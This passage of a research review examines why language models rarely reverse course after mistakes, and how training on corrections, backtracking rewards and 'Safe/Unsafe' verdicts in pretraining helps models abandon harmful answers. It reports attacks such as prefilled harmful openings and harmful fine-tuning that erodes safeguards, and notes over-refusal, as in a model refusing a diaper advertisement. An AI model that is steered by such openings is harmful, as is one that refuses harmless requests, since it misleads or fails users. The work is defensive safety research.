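If *b* is 10% per step, an agent with an *r* of 2% recovers from about 17% of its mistakes, and one with an *r* of 20% recovers from about 67%. Continuation bias would lower *r*, so it could do considerable harm over a long task even if it didn't change how often the agent makes mistakes.

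Agents recover fairly often. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors, an earlier and a later one from the same run, to see whether recovering once helps an agent recover again. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors without help. They recovered from 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types. A correction in the record may make another correction more likely, just as a record full of errors makes errors more likely. But some types of error are also easier to fix than others, which would produce the same pattern. Agents also have an advantage over a model writing a single answer, because a tool's error message can interrupt them much as another speaker would.

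Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, compared such an interruption with a change to the agent's own record. They took 319 unfinished planning tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They edited the record of what the agent had done but left the wrong value in place, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They scored the share of the next two or three entries needing work, usually including the wrong one, that held the right value at the end.

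| Change to the record | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The agent's own action rewritten to show the right value | 44% |
| A note with no useful content | 51% |
| A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value | 66% |

The rewritten action and the helpful note contained the same correct value, so both changes should have helped if the models were simply copying values they could see. One possible explanation is that models treat the record as a list of finished work, and so leave alone a step it shows as successfully completed.

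The note appeared in the user's role, which fits Tsui's finding that models respond better to mistakes outside their own turn. But it also stated that there was a mistake, so its effect can't be attributed to the role alone. The agents had at most 24 steps, and they used all of them in 80.1% of runs with the rewritten action but only 60.3% of runs with the helpful note. Some of the difference may therefore come from agents running out of steps.

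The experiment also shows that removing errors from a model's history has limits. In Sinha and colleagues' task, mistakes left a trace only in the conversation. An agent's mistake can remain in a database or a file after developers delete it from the history, and then the agent needs to know about it. In the earlier runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their tasks, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of these the environment still held a wrong value that the agent's own record showed as successfully set.

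## What happens when reversals are added to the training data

If language models seldom reverse course because their training text contains few reversals, adding reversals to that text should make them reverse course more often. Adding them during pretraining tests this explanation more strictly than adding them during post-training.

### Solutions with the mistakes left in

In the best-controlled experiment, Ye, Xu and colleagues (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) pretrained models on computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each room of a school. Each solution works out one quantity per sentence. The arithmetic is easy, so most errors come from starting on a quantity before working out the others it depends on.

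Some models learned only from error-free solutions. For the others, the program added mistakes. At the start of each step, it had a fixed chance of naming a quantity that the solution could not compute yet, followed at once by a special symbol that meant "go back". After each mistake, the chance of another was the same. With a chance of *p*, the average number of mistakes per step is therefore

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \cdots = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

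At 50%, the training text contains one withdrawn mistake for every correct step. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems.

The table shows accuracy on the longest test problems, which needed more operations than any problem in training, and average accuracy across all the tests.

| Chance of an added mistake | 23 operations | 32 operations | All tests |
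|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

Models trained with a 20% chance of mistakes still made few of their own, going back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Suppose a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples go wrong there. Each right continuation then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable option still gets the step right. Accuracy changed little when the mistaken words were left out of the loss so that the model never learned to predict them.

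This experiment isolates pretraining because the models had no post-training and the error-free text contained no examples of going back. However, accuracy can rise because a model corrects more of its mistakes or because it makes fewer, and the figures don't separate the two. The reversals were also very small. They involved withdrawing a name before it was used, which is much easier than abandoning a half-written answer.

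Real solutions don't come with labeled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they inserted a later step from the same solution and treated it as a mistake. At a 10% rate this raised average accuracy to 95.5%, but at 50% it lowered accuracy to 74.6%, far below that of models trained on error-free solutions. Some of the inserted steps were already valid at that point in the solution, so the models may have learned to retract correct steps.

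### Registering a mistake without correcting it

The models trained on error-free solutions often showed internal signs of their mistakes. Ye and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to test whether a quantity was ready to compute just after the model named it. The probe was right about 99% of the time overall. When a model made its first mistake in a solution, the probe indicated about 60% of the time that the quantity was not ready.

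Their explanation is that a model has to consider many quantities before it names one. Once it has named one, it turns to the values needed to compute that quantity and can more easily detect that some are missing. By then the mistake is already in the text, and a model trained only on error-free solutions has never learned to retract it.

The researchers also had a program delete the model's last sentence whenever the probe detected a mistake. The model then wrote the sentence again, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with about 95% for the best models pretrained on corrections. A perfect detector would have helped much more, so part of the shortfall came from the probe's rare errors. The result shows that being able to delete text helps little unless the model can also reliably detect its mistakes.

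### Adding corrections after pretraining

Ye and colleagues then took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on solutions with corrections. LoRA, the light version of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The table shows average accuracy with a 20% chance of mistakes.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% |
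| Error-free pretraining, then light fine-tuning | 85.2% to 92.9% |
| Error-free pretraining, then fine-tuning of all weights | 96.9% |
| Pretraining with corrections from the start | 96.2% |

Even with about as many training steps as pretraining, light fine-tuning hurt performance when it added few weights and helped only slightly when it added many. The researchers suggest that correcting a mistake requires the model to revise its internal computations, which a small adjustment may not achieve. They conclude that corrections should be included in pretraining.

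That conclusion goes further than the results support. Fine-tuning all the weights worked well, so the models didn't need to see corrections from the start. The fine-tuning used as much text as the original pretraining, so Ye and colleagues reasonably call it continued pretraining. But its success suggests that the amount of change to the network matters more than the order of training.

Tsui got a very different result with light fine-tuning. Tsui took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model pretrained largely on ordinary text, and trained it for two passes over 5,306 reasoning traces. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer before and after fine-tuning, depending on where the planted mistake was.

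| Questions | Mistake in model's response | Mistake in user's message | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| School math | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| Harder math | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

The blind spot, which measures how much less often a model recovers from its own mistakes than from a user's, fell by 76% on average. Part of this drop occurred because the model became worse at correcting the user's mistakes on two of the three sets, which narrowed the gap. If its accuracy on the user's school math mistakes had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot there would have been about 44% rather than 34.7%. But most of the improvement is real, since the model recovered from its own mistakes far more often on every set.

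Over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking and revising. But the traces also trained it to write at length, which gives a model that would otherwise have stopped after "The answer is 3" a chance to correct the error. The test also used planted mistakes, and Wu and colleagues found that training on planted errors transferred poorly to errors a model makes itself.

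Light fine-tuning probably worked for Tsui and not for Ye and colleagues because Llama's pretraining data already included some corrections. Ye and colleagues' models had to learn a new skill, while Llama only had to use an existing one more often. This is an inference, because the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and measures. But it fits the finding that adding "Wait" brings out corrections without any training, and Shah and colleagues' finding that models begin to correct themselves during pretraining.

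The amount of training data also supports this inference. Tsui compared two DeepSeek models trained on about 600,000 traces with the corresponding ordinary Llama models, and found that the blind spot was 84.1% smaller on average in the DeepSeek models. More than a hundred times as many traces gave only a slightly larger reduction. A stricter test would remove corrections from web text, pretrain a model on what remains, and apply Tsui's fine-tuning. If the inference is right, the fine-tuning should reduce the blind spot much less.

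### Practice at abandoning a harmful answer

The simplest way to teach a model to stop a harmful answer and refuse is to write the examples that the training data lacks. Qi and colleagues used recovery examples, each containing a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They applied the loss only to the refusal, so the model learned to switch to refusing without being trained to produce the harmful text. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way, the share of harmful responses after a harmful opening fell from about half to a few percent.

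When a model begins a harmful response and then refuses, the user can still see the harmful opening. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), Sel, Keshava and colleagues trained models to remove it. After writing something harmful, the model outputs one special token for the type of harm and another for the number of tokens to delete. A separate program deletes that many tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues from there. The deleted text stays in the model's context, so the model still reverses course by adding text.

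Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers insert a harmful passage at a plausible point in a good answer from the model, then train the model to delete the passage and finish the original answer. Their formula for this stage leaves the harmful passage out of the model's input, presumably by mistake, since the model would then have nothing to delete. In the second stage, the model writes its own responses, and another language model acts as a critic and assigns a reward.

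| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without deleting anything | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and leaves it in | −1 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |

These numbers determine how sure a model should be before it turns back. Let *q* be the probability that the passage just written is harmful, and suppose that the rest of the response will be safe and useful. Deleting the passage earns *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) on average, and leaving it in earns (1 − *q*) − *q*. The two are equal when

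$$1.5q - 0.5 = 1 - 2q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\%.$$

The penalty for needless deletion keeps the model from backtracking when there is only weak evidence of a mistake. But the model gets the same reward for correcting a mistake as for never making it, so training does little to discourage mistakes that the model can reliably fix.

Sel and colleagues tested backtracking training by inserting harmful text in the middle of responses. The ordinary version of Llama 3 8B produced harmful responses in 81% of cases, and reinforcement learning without backtracking lowered this only to 61%. The first stage of backtracking training, which supplies examples of reversals, lowered it to 5%, and both stages together lowered it to 3%. The first stage alone also did about as well as the full method in the smaller Llama and Gemma models, so the examples accounted for nearly all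 of the gain on this test.

The way researchers write reversal examples affects how much training on them lowers the quality of the model's answers. When Sel and colleagues trained a model on data from an earlier backtracking method, a judge preferred the ordinary model's answers 71.8% of the time. When they instead inserted harmful passages into the model's own good answers, the figure fell to 50.6%, close to an even split.

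### Starting from the model's own failures

Inserted passages may not resemble the harmful text that a model would write itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, therefore trained reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reasons about a prompt while a second model labels each token as safe or unsafe.
2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, a program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores everything up to that point.
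3. The training program starts new responses from the stored openings, and turns to ordinary prompts only when it has none left. The model writes several continuations of each opening.
4. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a safe answer and 0 otherwise. For harmless prompts, the answer must also not be a refusal.

The program discards the oldest openings as new ones arrive, so the model practices on mistakes it still makes. This addresses the shortage of practice in ordinary reinforcement learning.

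Self-ReSET still needs some successful reversals to reward. The method compares continuations of the same opening and learns only when their rewards differ. If a model turns back 10% of the time, a group of eight continuations has a 57% chance of containing at least one success:

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^8 \approx 0.57.$$

If the model reverses only 0.1% of the time, the chance that a group contains a reversal is 0.8%, so the model learns nothing from nearly every group. A method like this therefore works best on models that already reverse sometimes, such as reasoning models.

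Zhang and colleagues trained three open reasoning models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. After training, these models were better at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, especially unfamiliar attempts, and they recovered from unsafe reasoning more often than models trained with competing methods. These models also kept their mathematical ability and still answered harmless requests.

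Safety training often causes needless refusals. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, link these refusals to models' inability to reverse course. They gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning mostly stayed safe, but when it became harmful, the final answer tended to become harmful too. In their view, a model that cannot consider a harmful reading of an ambiguous request and then back away from it has to refuse as soon as the request looks suspicious.

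To fix this, the researchers reward the model for starting badly and ending well. On harmful prompts, the reasoning receives a reward of up to 0.3 for being harmful, while the answer receives a higher reward the safer it is. When the researchers first gave every token the combined reward, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers became less helpful. Rewarding each part separately worked better. The resulting model, with 1.5 billion weights, had the best balance of safety and helpfulness among the open models of its size that they tested, and it was harder to mislead with harmful reasoning inserted by someone else.

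All of these methods start from pretrained models. Their results show that models can learn to abandon a harmful answer, and that training them to recover from a bad opening is an effective way to teach this. People who blame post-training would predict the same results, so they don't show whether pretraining caused the problem.

### Safety measures in pretraining text

Researchers have also changed pretraining text to make models safer, but most of these changes don't add reversals. *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper by Maini and colleagues, rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which someone refuses a request, and placed warning tags at random positions in harmful text. The dialogues teach a model to refuse a request but not to stop after it has begun to help.

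In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They started with safe text only and added these safety measures from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the measures began after 20% or 60% of pretraining and least safe when they never began, so removing harmful text was not enough to make a model safe. After further training on harmless math problems, which can weaken safeguards, starting at about 20% worked best. An early start was better for a decoding method that drops partial responses likely to lead to a warning tag. When the measures began early, this method also slightly increased needless refusals. Under ordinary sampling, an early start made models slightly more willing to answer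 harmless requests.

Models that started later were also trained on fewer rewritten pages and refusals, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not always produce a safer model, which suggests that timing has its own effect. The experiment didn't add reversals to the pretraining text, so it can't show whether more of them would weaken continuation bias.

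### Text that stops when it becomes unsafe

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, came closer to adding reversals. They divided educational web pages into segments of up to 100 words, used a small classifier to judge each one, and inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after it. An unsafe verdict also named the kind of harm and came with the end-of-text marker, so harmful passages in the altered text were regularly followed by a stop.

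This is a limited change of course, because the text ends without a refusal, an explanation or a better answer. It is still a useful test of whether a model's tendency to continue follows the frequencies in its training text.

To separate the verdicts from other safety measures, Li and colleagues first invented a set of drugs and their effects. A model was allowed to say what a drug does, but not to name a drug that would cause a given harm. The table shows how often small models gave forbidden answers when the researchers supplied the start of a response, and after further training on harmless examples.

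| Pretraining text | With a supplied start | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Forbidden statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Forbidden statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the forbidden statements did not remove the knowledge, because models could infer forbidden answers from permitted facts. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on permitted questions fell to 53.9%, compared with 75.0% for the model with verdicts.

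That model's post-training examples also included verdicts. A model with verdicts only in post-training gave forbidden answers 44.2% of the time when the start of the response was supplied, so adding verdicts to pretraining made a large difference.

The clearest evidence on real web text comes from base models. Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, with and without verdicts, then prompted them with the beginnings of harmful texts. The model trained without verdicts produced harmful completions 9.89% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 2.92% of the time. Adding a short note to each verdict about how one segment leads to the next lowered the rate to 1.01%. Compared with the model trained without verdicts, the odds of a harmful completion were lower by factors of about 3.6 with verdicts alone and 11 with the notes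 added.

The comparison isolates the effect of pretraining. As the argument from text statistics predicts, models trained on text in which harmful passages regularly stop also tend to stop their own. However, the verdicts also taught the models to recognize harmful text, which could explain some of the improvement. In a separate test after post-training, a model trained on verdicts in both stages identified 91.2% of unsafe examples, compared with 80.4% for one trained on them only in post-training.

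The benefit didn't last through ordinary post-training. The next table shows the share of responses that complied with a harmful request when the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Pretraining with verdicts | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Adding verdicts to pretraining alone did not change the odds of compliance. Adding them to post-training alone cut the odds about eightfold, and adding them to both stages cut the odds by a further factor of about 2.7.

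Pretraining alone may have failed because ordinary post-training examples contain no verdicts, which teaches a model that an assistant's responses don't include them. A reversal in normal prose, such as "Actually, I shouldn't explain this", might survive post-training better because it looks like the rest of an assistant's writing.

Training on recovery examples does not always solve the problem. Li and colleagues included examples like those of Qi and colleagues in their post-training data, apparently for all of their models, but the model without verdicts still complied in 64.2% of cases. There may have been too few of these examples to matter in such a large and varied data set.

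The verdicts worked best when they came often. In smaller models, the compliance rate was 21% with a verdict every 100 words, 39% with one every 300 words, and 33% with one every 1,000. In the published examples, the model stopped after finishing the phrase or sentence that the researchers had started. Claude 3.5 Haiku also began refusing at the end of a sentence, so frequent verdicts may help by giving a model more points at which stopping is normal.

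The verdicts caused no clear increase in needless refusals. The model with verdicts gave helpful responses to 96.0% of harmless requests, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. The model from *Safety Pretraining* scored 88.7%, and once refused to write an advertisement for diapers. It had different post-training and about six times as much pretraining, so its lower score can't be attributed to its safety data alone.

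A model that learns to reverse course from verdicts in its pretraining data can evidently lose the habit during later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the researchers' model gave harmful responses in 79.5% of cases. The rate was 7% when they mixed a few of the original examples into the fine-tuning and prompted the model to begin with a verdict.

None of these pretraining experiments added the text that is missing according to the original argument, in which someone agrees to a request, starts to help, and then refuses. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same corpus with different extra dialogues. In one set, the helper would start to comply and then decline, and in the other, the helper would decline from the start. Both models would then get the same ordinary post-training and be given the same harmful openings to continue. If models rarely turn back because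 late refusals are rare in text, the model trained on late refusals should turn back more often than the other.
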